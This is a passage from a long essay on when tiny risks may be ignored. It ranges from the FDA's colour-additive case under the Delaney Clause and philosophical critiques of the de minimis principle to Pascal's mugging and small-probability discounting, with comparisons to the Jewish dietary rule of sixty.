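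Federal law seemed to forbid this. The Delaney Clause, part of a 1960 law on colour additives, bars the FDA from approving an additive that it finds to "induce cancer in man or animal." Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and a federal appeals court in Washington had to decide whether the clause contained an unwritten exception for trivial risks. Writing for the court in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), Judge Williams concluded "with some reluctance" that it did not.

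### One in a million

A panel of government scientists had estimated the risks by using the animal tests to work out how the risk changes with the dose, then estimating how much of each dye reaches users. Such tests use very high doses because a laboratory has few animals and little time, while millions of people may use a cosmetic for decades. The panel made cautious assumptions where evidence was lacking. It put the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19.

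The FDA claimed the authority to ignore any lifetime risk below one in a million. It had already used that figure in 1982, when it applied the ordinary safety standard to another dye, Green No. 6. The Environmental Protection Agency used the same figure in general guidelines in 1984 and for hazardous waste in 1986. Williams noted these precedents but declined to rule on where the threshold should be. Other regulators use different thresholds. According to law professor Matthew Adler's *Why De Minimis?* (2007), the federal workplace safety agency does not regulate a carcinogen if a worker's lifetime risk is well below one in a thousand.

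To show how small one in a million is, Williams borrowed comparisons from the cosmetics industry. A person runs that lifetime risk by eating one peanut every 250 days, if it contains the permitted level of aflatoxins, which can cause liver cancer. Spending just under 17 hours a year in Denver instead of Washington carries the same risk, because cosmic radiation is stronger there. Red No. 19 carried a ninth of that risk. The court assumed the estimates were right and agreed that both dyes' risks were trivial.

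### Why the court allowed no exception

The FDA relied on the maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles." In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), the same court had made this close to a presumption. Unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid," an agency can probably exempt cases where regulation would achieve almost nothing. But the exemption has to serve the purpose of the law, and an agency can't justify it merely by showing that the costs of regulation exceed the benefits.

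One reason for the maxim is to save officials' time, but that didn't apply here, because the FDA had to do extra work to show that the risks were trivial. A better reason is that a strict rule can defeat its own purpose. Williams imagined a manufacturer who can't use a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 million, and switches to a dye that is toxic in some other way, with a risk of 1 in 10 million. The law does not demand zero risk for hazards other than cancer, so the second dye could be legal even though it is twice as dangerous.

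The court still found that Congress had been extraordinarily rigid. The law has the FDA weigh several factors for other hazards, including likely exposure, but the agency must ban any additive that induces cancer, without weighing anything else. The history of the clause supported this reading. Some scientists had asked Congress to let officials permit a minute amount of a carcinogen if experts judged it "probably without hazard," and a House committee refused. The committee relied on Arthur Flemming, the secretary of health, education and welfare, who testified that nobody knew how to set a safe dose.

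The government accepted that the dyes might carry some risk but had calculated that the risk was tiny. It pointed out that it was not claiming to know a safe dose. Williams thought this weakened its case, because a Congress that would not permit doses scientists believed harmless would hardly permit doses they believed slightly harmful. That inference is a little hasty, since Flemming had objected that officials had no basis for choosing a dose, and by 1986 the FDA had a method, though a rough one. But Flemming had also promised that if scientists ever found a basis, the administration would ask Congress for the power to set limits. The FDA had claimed that power without waiting for Congress to grant it.

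During the lawsuit, the FDA also argued that "induce cancer" was a legal term of art that did not cover a dye with only a trivial risk. Williams replied that high-dose animal testing was already standard in 1960, and that Congress had plainly meant to include laboratory animals.

Williams also suggested that Congress might have wanted an absolute rule because cancer frightened people and banning a few dyes seemed to sacrifice little. Congressman Delaney, who gave the clause its name, said colour additives had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal." Williams added that Congress could change the rule if it turned out badly. "That moment may well have arrived," he wrote, "but we cannot provide the desired escape."

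The same opinion left open what would happen to another dye, Red No. 3. It had apparently given rats tumours, and the FDA was investigating whether it did so only indirectly, by affecting the thyroid. Manufacturers went on using it in sweets, cakes and icing for decades. In January 2025, after a petition cited two studies of male rats, the FDA revoked its approval for food and for drugs that people swallow (FDA 2025). The agency explained that the dye causes cancer in those rats through a hormonal mechanism that humans don't have. In 1986 the FDA had wanted to ignore a very small risk, but this time it said that the science did not support claims of a risk to people. The clause still required a ban, so the agency revoked the approval "as a matter of law." Food manufacturers have until January 15, 2027 to change their recipes, and drug manufacturers until January 18, 2028.

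### Counting people

A risk that is trivial for each person can still harm many people if enough of them face it. Suppose all 340 million Americans faced the stated worst-case risk over their lifetimes. At 1 in a million, about 340 would get cancer. At 1 in 9 million, the figure for Red No. 19, about 38 would. At 1 in 19 billion, the figure for Orange No. 17, the expected number of cases is 0.02, which means roughly a 2 per cent chance of even one.

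The real numbers would probably be much lower. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, filed in 1988 to oppose Supreme Court review of the case, stressed that the FDA had made a worst-case assumption at every stage. The brief concluded that in all likelihood nobody would ever get cancer from either dye. That follows even from the worst-case figure for Orange No. 17, but for Red No. 19 it depends on how far the panel had overstated the risk and how many people used the dye.

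In *Against 'Individual Risk'*, Adler argues that regulators should look at totals like these. Individual risk is the extra chance of death a hazard imposes on one person, while population risk is the number of deaths it causes. An agency that looks only at individual risk can get its priorities backwards. A waste dump that exposed each of its 100 neighbours to a risk of 1 in 10,000 would fail the one-in-a-million test, although the expected number of deaths is 0.01. A food additive that exposed 340 million people to a risk of slightly less than one in a million would pass, although it would be expected to kill nearly 340. Protecting the neighbours from an unfair share of the danger could justify regulating the dump, but it doesn't explain why the additive should be exempt.

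In *Why De Minimis?*, Adler objects to low-probability cutoffs of every kind. An ideal official would choose the policy with the highest expected welfare. For any outcome, such as a particular person's death from cancer, the expected welfare of a policy is

(probability of the death × expected welfare if it happens) + (probability of no death × expected welfare if it doesn't).

As the death becomes less likely, the first term gets less weight, but it never suddenly drops out. A cutoff can therefore be justified only as a shortcut for officials who lack the time or ability to calculate everything, or as a restraint on officials who might not follow better rules. Adler thinks the first reason may justify some cutoffs, but that nobody has worked out which. He is more doubtful about the second, because a cutoff often depends on a risk assessment that people can dispute. The dyes give little support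 to the shortcut argument, since the FDA needed a full risk assessment before it could ignore the risk.

### Towns and playgrounds

The philosophers Lundgren and Stefánsson start from the same problem in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020). Even a one-in-a-trillion risk of death would mean about 100 million deaths if 10<sup>20</sup> people faced it. Any sensible threshold must therefore depend on how many people face the risk, and someone has to decide which people to count.

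Suppose 34,000 towns of 10,000 people each consider a chemical with a one-in-a-million risk of death. The expected number of deaths in each town is 0.01, and each town ignores the risk. Across all the towns, about 340 people will die. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a rule for ignoring tiny risks can't be right if it ignores a death that is practically certain. The alternative is to apply the threshold to everyone at once, including future people, and to account for the other chemicals that regulators will approve. No official could do that, and the threshold was supposed to help people who can't calculate everything.

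The first half of this dilemma is less of a problem for the FDA, which decides for the whole country and can multiply each person's risk by 340 million. The second half is harder to avoid, because the agency looks at dyes one at a time. Williams noted that a person would have to be exposed to more than 2,000 chemicals, each with a one-in-a-million risk, to reach a hundredth of the risk from smoking. That is reassuring for one person, but 2,000 such chemicals would cause about 680,000 cancers across 340 million people.

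A second argument counts only against rules that ignore small risks completely. In it, a risk analyst must rank two playground paints by their effects on health. The paints are identical except that paint B contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. The numbers in the table rank the outcomes, and the third column is the case where a child with the condition comes to play.

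| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paint B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Paint A is better than paint B in State 3 and no worse in any other state, which decision theorists call statewise dominance. But if State 3's probability falls below the threshold, the analyst has to rank the paints as equal. Lundgren and Stefánsson say that no good rule for handling risk can rank them this way. They are surely right about this case, though a rule that ignored small risks except to break ties would correctly rank paint A higher.

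Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defended the principle. They observed that most of the debate had treated risk as a matter of probability, and they also considered approaches based on uncertainty. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, quote them as calling it a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice." Requiring good knowledge as well as a low probability would be sensible, since it would stop officials from dismissing a risk that nobody had studied properly. But it doesn't help with the playground example, which works even if the analyst is certain about both paints.

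### Ignoring the abnormal

The philosopher Martin Smith proposed a different test, under which people may ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, however probable they are. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A 20-minute bus ride that takes an hour is abnormal because something must have caused the delay, such as a breakdown or a diversion. An opponent's unusually good poker hand is not abnormal, since luck is enough to explain it.

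Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, illustrate the main attraction of this idea with an example from Smith. A house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, split equally between two types at 1 in 20,000 each. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, the owner may ignore each type separately but not asbestos in general, so the answer depends on how the owner describes the risk. Abnormality does not add up in this way, because finding asbestos of any type is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two types.

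This consistency has a drawback. If a death in any given town is abnormal enough to ignore, then so is a death in at least one of the 34,000 towns, even though that is practically certain. Lundgren and Stefánsson make a similar complaint about conditions that are abnormal but common. They also object that abnormal diseases can be cheap to treat, and that extreme levels of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release, are more abnormal and more dangerous than ordinary levels. The playground problem also returns if the child's condition is abnormal as well as rare.

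In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith replies that what counts as abnormal depends on the evidence. A person with no symptoms and no known tick bite can reasonably ignore Lyme disease when booking a holiday, but finding a bite might change that. A clean test result might make a high radon level abnormal, but knowing that building materials usually release little radon does not. For the playground, he suggests using ordinary expected value to break ties, which makes paint A the better choice.

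The tie-break works only if the paints are otherwise exactly equal. If paint A costs a cent more, a calculation that leaves out the sick child favours paint B, and Smith would let the analyst choose it. He would also let the analyst choose paint A by ordinary expected value, but that doesn't make it any more acceptable to choose paint B to save a cent. His test would probably not have helped the FDA either. If average radon levels can't make a dangerous level abnormal, it is hard to see how a figure of 1 in 9 million could make a cancer abnormal.

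### Traces in a pot and odds of cancer

Neither Williams nor Lundgren and Stefánsson discuss Jewish law, but nullification faces some of the same problems. The rule of sixty measures how much forbidden food is in a pot, while the FDA's threshold measures the chance that someone will get cancer. That chance depends on the amount of dye, its potency and how people use it.

American regulators have a closer equivalent for additives that do not cause cancer. According to Adler, they find the highest dose with no observed harm in animals and typically divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. On Tosafot's reading, the factor of sixty is a similar safety margin. Both methods depend on finding a level at which the effect disappears, which Abaye thought the sages had done for taste. Flemming denied that anyone had done so for carcinogens.

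The law has also let the FDA ignore a carcinogen inside a larger product. Williams distinguishes the case of the two dyes from *Scott v. FDA* (1984), which concerned Green No. 5. That dye contained traces of an impurity that caused cancer in animals, but the dye as a whole did not. Another federal appeals court let the FDA's approval stand. The FDA had judged the whole mixture, as a cook tastes the whole stew. Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19 failed that test because the dyes themselves had caused the cancers.

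The two systems differ most in what happens to the part that the law ignores. If sixty parts of meat nullify some fat, everyone who eats the stew swallows a little of it, and under halakha they have done nothing wrong. A legal rule can change the status of meat, as the Rosh thought it did for the three pieces, but it can't change what a dye does to the body. If Red No. 19 did cause 38 cancers, those people would be ill however the law classified the risk. They would also be harmed under a rule that mainly benefited the manufacturers and their other customers, whereas the owner who gets to keep the three pieces of meat is also the one who eats them.

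Halakha has its own version of the problem with the towns, in the Vilna Gaon's case of the two travellers and the grave. But some of its rules do look at the total, including the majority view that nullified fat reawakens when more falls in, and Rashba's ban on eating all three pieces of meat together. The FDA's threshold had no such provision for a second dye. (Halakha is equally piecemeal when the forbidden foods taste different.)

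Flemming told Congress that because people already encountered some carcinogens inadvertently, it was more important to protect them from the "deliberate introduction" of others. This resembles the halakhic ban on deliberately diluting forbidden food, but Flemming wanted to limit total exposure, and a dose of dye is just as dangerous if it gets into a product by accident. Under halakha, a mixture that would be permitted if it came about by accident can be forbidden to the cook who made it deliberately.

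The clause may have more in common with the rule about food that will be permitted tomorrow. Rashi explained that such food is not nullified because its owner can easily wait. Congress similarly thought that people could easily do without a few colours. Representative Sullivan said at the hearings that women liked bright lipstick, but that if manufacturers couldn't make it safely, "we prefer to do without these particular shades."

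## Pascal's mugging: treating tiny probabilities as zero

The FDA wanted to ignore a small chance of a familiar harm. Pascal's mugging, a philosophical thought experiment, involves a far smaller chance but has no limit on the stakes. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day and use magic to repay him in extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10<sup>-16</sup>. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet, which holds money worth one happy day to Pascal.

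Pascal decides by expected value, and a 10<sup>-16</sup> chance of 10<sup>18</sup> happy days is worth 100 days. That is 99 more than the day he gives up, so he hands over the wallet. A more sceptical Pascal would be no safer, because the mugger can always raise the offer. If Pascal put the chance at only 10<sup>-20</sup>, an offer of 10<sup>25</sup> happy days would still have an expected value of 100,000 days.

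Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, had invented the case two years earlier in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill 3^^^^3 simulated people. In this notation, 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that gave simpler hypotheses higher probabilities. A few symbols can describe an enormous number, so the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. He had no solution, but said he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay.

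Pascal could object that bigger promises are harder to believe. Bostrom's mugger avoids this by asking for a single probability that covers any promise, before he names a number. Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023) continues the dialogue. Pascal refuses to give a single probability and instead offers a formula in which the probability falls as the reward rises. The mugger then produces a boss who can multiply the number of muggers, which makes the expected value infinite. Pascal can write a formula in which the probability falls faster, but he admits that he would choose it only to keep his wallet.

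### Counting small chances as nothing

Small-probability discounting avoids the argument about formulas. Pascal picks a threshold, say 10<sup>-10</sup>, and treats any smaller probability as zero before he calculates. The mugger's promise is then worth nothing, and Pascal would lose one happy day by paying. A larger offer doesn't change this, because zero times any number is zero.

The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating tiny probabilities as zero in 1714, while working on the problem now called the St Petersburg game. In the usual version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is one coin if that happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Each possible prize adds half a coin to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. He concluded in his letters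 that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls" (*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, translated by Richard Pulskamp, 2013).

In 1728 he tried to work out a threshold from the refusal to pay 20 coins. Someone who refuses must regard a prize of 32 coins or more as impossible. The chance of such a prize is 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 and so on, which adds up to 1/32. If that person treats every chance of 1/32 or less as zero, the game is worth two coins. But the prize of 16 coins has a chance of exactly 1/32, and when Bernoulli repeated the calculation in 1732 he included it and got two and a half. (The rabbis had a similar problem in deciding whether the non-kosher egg was one of the sixty-one.)

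Bernoulli admitted that nobody could fix the limit precisely, since a chance of 1/100 is hardly more negligible than one of 1/99. His correspondent Gabriel Cramer preferred to cap the value of money. Cramer could ask himself how much wealth he would enjoy, but said he could never tell at what point a probability became zero.

Decision theorists mostly followed Cramer in setting an upper limit on value. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that such a limit is hard to accept in ethics. In Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), a coin toss decides between a world with many happy lives and a world where someone has a headache. If the happy lives already come close to the maximum value, adding a vast number more to the first world might not make up for one extra headache in the second.

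### Where to put the threshold

Nicolaus's uncle, Jacob Bernoulli, had proposed that magistrates decide whether a judge needed 99/100 of certainty or 999/1000, in a passage quoted in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer, 2010). Judges would then be unable to favour one side. The rule of sixty has the same advantage over a cook's opinion, even if the number is partly a convention.

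Later writers proposed thresholds of their own. The figures for Condorcet and Monton are as Kosonen reports them.

| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli, 1728 | 1 in 32 | What follows from refusing to pay 20 coins |
| Buffon, 1777 | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day |
| Condorcet, 18th century | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day |
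| Bradley Monton, 2019 | 1 in 2 quadrillion | A personal choice, within reason |

Bernoulli used 1/32 only to test an assumption. Buffon, a French naturalist, recommended his figure, arguing that a healthy man of 56 isn't afraid of dying today. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who accepted that people ignore very small probabilities but saw no theoretical reason to prefer 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-10</sup>, which is a hundred thousand times smaller.

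Monton's threshold would let Bostrom's Pascal refuse the mugger, but only narrowly. The chance that the mugger keeps his promise is 1 in 10 quadrillion, a fifth of the threshold. If it were 1 in a quadrillion, it would be twice the threshold and Pascal would have to pay.

Neugebauer asked people how much they would pay for versions of the St Petersburg game with different maximum prizes. They offered no more for versions that allowed over six tails in a row than for shorter ones, and he concluded that they ignored prizes with a chance of 1 in 64 or less. In follow-up studies the offers stopped rising even sooner, at a chance of about 1 in 16. The 1/64 threshold is close to the 1/61 of the rule of sixty only by coincidence, since the chances in this game can only be halves, quarters, eighths and so on. The experiments support Bernoulli's guess about behaviour, but people may be wrong to ignore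 such chances, since most of them would refuse to board a plane with a 1 in 64 chance of a fatal crash.

People take precautions against risks of around one in a million. Airlines, for example, train pilots for engine failures. Most people who work on the dangers of AI think those dangers are far more likely than that, so a reason to refuse the mugger doesn't justify dismissing their work. The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt is sensible at such odds, but denies that this justifies arbitrarily large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of something wonderful.

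### Which chances to ignore

Monton argued that people should treat tiny probabilities as zero, a rule he named Nicolausian discounting. Nicholas Smith had earlier made the weaker claim that people may do so but don't have to. On Smith's view, Pascal can rationally keep his wallet, and another person in Pascal's position can rationally hand it over.

Both positions need a precise rule. Kosonen starts with the simplest, which is to assume that any outcome with a probability below the threshold won't happen and then maximise expected value. As with the playground paints, this rule can't rank a free lottery ticket above no ticket if the chance of winning is below the threshold. Breaking ties solves only the simplest cases.

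The simple rule also depends on how finely people describe the outcomes. In a lottery with 20 billion tickets, each with a slightly different prize, every prize has a 1 in 20 billion chance. With a threshold of 1 in 10 billion, the rule ignores them all, even though the player is certain to win something. In what Kosonen calls tail discounting, people rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends. This keeps nearly all of the lottery's prizes in the calculation and avoids the problem with the free ticket.

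Tail discounting has a different weakness, because a trader can exploit someone who uses it. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10 billion, and a woman holds a ticket that becomes valid only if a coin lands heads. A valid ticket has a 1.5 in 10 billion chance of winning a vast prize. Before the toss, her overall chance is half that, which she treats as zero, so she pays a cent to swap the ticket for one that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. If it does, the original ticket's chance rises above the threshold, and she pays another cent to get it back, so she has spent two cents to end up with the ticket she started with. She could avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, but Kosonen considers this kind of exploitation one of the hardest problems for any version of discounting.

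Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of choosing which small chances to ignore leads either to decisions as extreme as paying the mugger or to circular preferences, even if the threshold varies with the situation.

### Dividing risks and adding them up

A 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe over a century is about 1 in 5 billion per minute, or 1 in 300 billion per second. With a threshold of 1 in 10 billion, someone should prepare for the catastrophe if they calculate the risk per minute, but ignore it if they calculate the risk per second. Even Buffon's example has this problem. If the man of 56 ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying every day, he ignores a chance of about 3.6 per cent over the year, and might never make a will.

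Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, concludes that discounting inevitably depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Defenders can group outcomes that are equally good or bad, so that death at 10:01 and death at 10:02 count as one outcome. This works for Buffon's man if he considers the year as a whole, but it gives him no reason to consider the year rather than the day.

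Small chances can also add up across people, as they did in the 34,000 towns. In one of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it. If ten million systems each have an independent 1 in ten million chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. But operators who ignore chances below one in a million will each treat their own chance of success as zero, so nobody will launch if launching has any downside.

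The operators could ask what they can achieve together instead of what each can achieve alone. This gives the right answer, but then whether an operator should launch depends on how many other systems exist, even if the operator can't affect them. An operator with the only system in the world, and the same 1 in ten million chance, should still do nothing.

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't defeat longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter most. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) presents a more worrying case, in which a stranger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint. This mugger doesn't need magic, because everyday actions have some minute chance of affecting humanity's future.

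### The case for paying

Some philosophers accept that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than a modest benefit that is certain. Critics call this view fanaticism, and Hayden Wilkinson used the same name when he defended it in 2022. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas explain why the view is hard to avoid.

Suppose a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years instead. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years at 99.9 per cent of the previous probability, and so on. Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the prize by ten and barely changes the odds. After 50,000 trades, her chance of getting anything is less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>, so she will almost certainly die that night.

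She can respond in three ways. She can accept every trade, which is fanatical. She can refuse one of them, turning down a vastly better prize because it is slightly less likely. Or she can approve of each trade but not of the whole series, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Discounting takes the second way, but only after many trades. With a threshold of 10<sup>-10</sup>, the woman accepts 23,014 trades and refuses the next. By then she has given up a guaranteed year of life for a chance of about 1 in 10 billion. Kosonen raises the same objection to any threshold, because a chance just above it can still outweigh any guaranteed benefit if the prize is large enough. A vague threshold makes the refusal look less arbitrary, but she still trades away the year.

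Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to do without a threshold. He requires people to choose an option only if it stochastically dominates the alternatives, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. This requirement is weak by itself. But people who care about the total value in the world are very unsure how much there is already, and Tarsney proves that adding enough of this uncertainty makes many ordinary good bets dominant. Bets that depend on tiny chances of huge payoffs are much less likely to become dominant, so people are permitted to turn them down. The boundary between the two kinds of bet depends on how uncertain people are about the total, rather than on a number someone chose.

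### Other reasons to keep the wallet

Hiller and Hasan think it is irrational to ignore probabilities just because they are small. In their dialogue, a stranger points out that another being from the mugger's dimension might reward Pascal for refusing to pay. For every unlikely benefit of paying, there is an equally unlikely benefit of not paying, which Pascal has overlooked only because nobody mentioned it. These benefits cancel out, so Pascal keeps his wallet.

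Hiller and Hasan also answer the problem of dividing risks. The mugger says he might knock Pascal out at any of countless instants, each with a negligible probability. Pascal can't ignore these risks, because stepping back makes each one less likely and nothing offsets that benefit.

But the cancellation has to be exact, as Yudkowsky had noticed. If the chance of a reward for paying is greater by even 10<sup>-22</sup>, a promise of 10<sup>24</sup> days is still worth 100 days. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no reason to think either group is worth more. They also suggest that a being with unlimited powers would have little need for Pascal's wallet, so the request is evidence against the mugger's story. This is a good reason for doubt, but it only lowers the probability, and the mugger can respond by promising more.

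In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek proposes ignoring outlandish possibilities rather than improbable ones. He compares the mugger with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. Both want only pocket change, and giving it to either will probably achieve nothing. But snow in Los Angeles fits what people know about the weather, while the mugger's magic would overturn their understanding of the world. Kaczmarek would therefore let people ignore the mugger but not the warlord. A probability threshold can't separate the two cases if they are equally improbable.

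Rabbi Michael Abraham, who used expected value to explain why a majority nullifies forbidden meat, rejects that method for many one-off decisions. His *A Look at Pascal's Wager and Expected-Value Reasoning* discusses Pascal's argument that people should live religiously because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs what they give up. Abraham thinks the arithmetic is right, but that an average is little help in judging a single gamble when one outcome is almost certain. He imagines a coin that has a 1 in a billion chance of landing heads and pays a billion billion dollars if it does. The expected value is a billion dollars, yet someone who plays once will almost certainly get nothing. In his view, the wager may persuade a person who is evenly divided about God, but not a convinced atheist.

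This is consistent with his account of the meat, since kitchen accidents happen often enough for averages to be meaningful. But it is unclear how many repetitions are enough. A person who played Abraham's coin game every day for a lifetime, about 30,000 times, would still have only a 1 in 33,000 chance of ever winning.

### Forbidden fat and improbable promises

Writers on discounting tiny probabilities don't draw on the rule of sixty, which concerns how much forbidden food is in a mixture rather than how likely something is. In a pot that just meets the rule, fat makes up 1/61 of the contents, and everyone knows it is there. As a probability, 1/61 is about 164 times Buffon's threshold and 16,000 times the FDA's. The rabbis did not ignore chances like that when lives were at stake, since Samuel required a rescue at one in ten.

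Still, the fixed ratio suggests an answer to the problem of dividing risks. If a cook ladles the stew into ten bowls and the fat has spread evenly, each bowl still has one part fat to sixty parts meat. Rav Ashi refused when his son proposed a lower ratio for half an olive-bulk of fat. A threshold for risk could likewise be a rate, such as one in a million per year. A 1 per cent risk per century is about 1 in 10,000 per year, which is a hundred times too high, and it is still a hundred times too high if both rates are given per second. But a hazard of 1 in 2 million per year would always be ignored, although it would probably happen within 2 million years. A rate is also hard to apply to the mugger's promise, because he makes it only once.

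The rule of reawakening suggests a way to deal with risks that add up. Under the majority view, nullified fat counts again when more of the same fat falls into the pot. People could similarly keep a running total of the risks they have ignored, and stop ignoring them once the total passes the threshold, as it would in the case of the ten million asteroid defences. The Ra'avad's view, on which nullified fat stays nullified, is closer to ordinary discounting.

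The comparison is weaker for risks that follow one another in time. Fat that fell into the pot yesterday is still there today, but a man who survived a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying yesterday does not carry that risk into today. His running total should therefore cover only the risks ahead of him, and he has to decide how far ahead to look. The cook also knows to count only what is in the pot, while the asteroid operators have no similar way to decide whose chances to add to their own. Lundgren and Stefánsson raised the same difficulty about the towns.

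Another difference is that nullification has exceptions for important things. No number of permitted rings nullifies an idol's ring, and no amount of ordinary meat nullifies a forbidden piece fit for guests. Discounting ignores a small enough chance however much depends on it, which is how it stops the mugger. If it made an exception for important things, he could get around it by promising something important enough.
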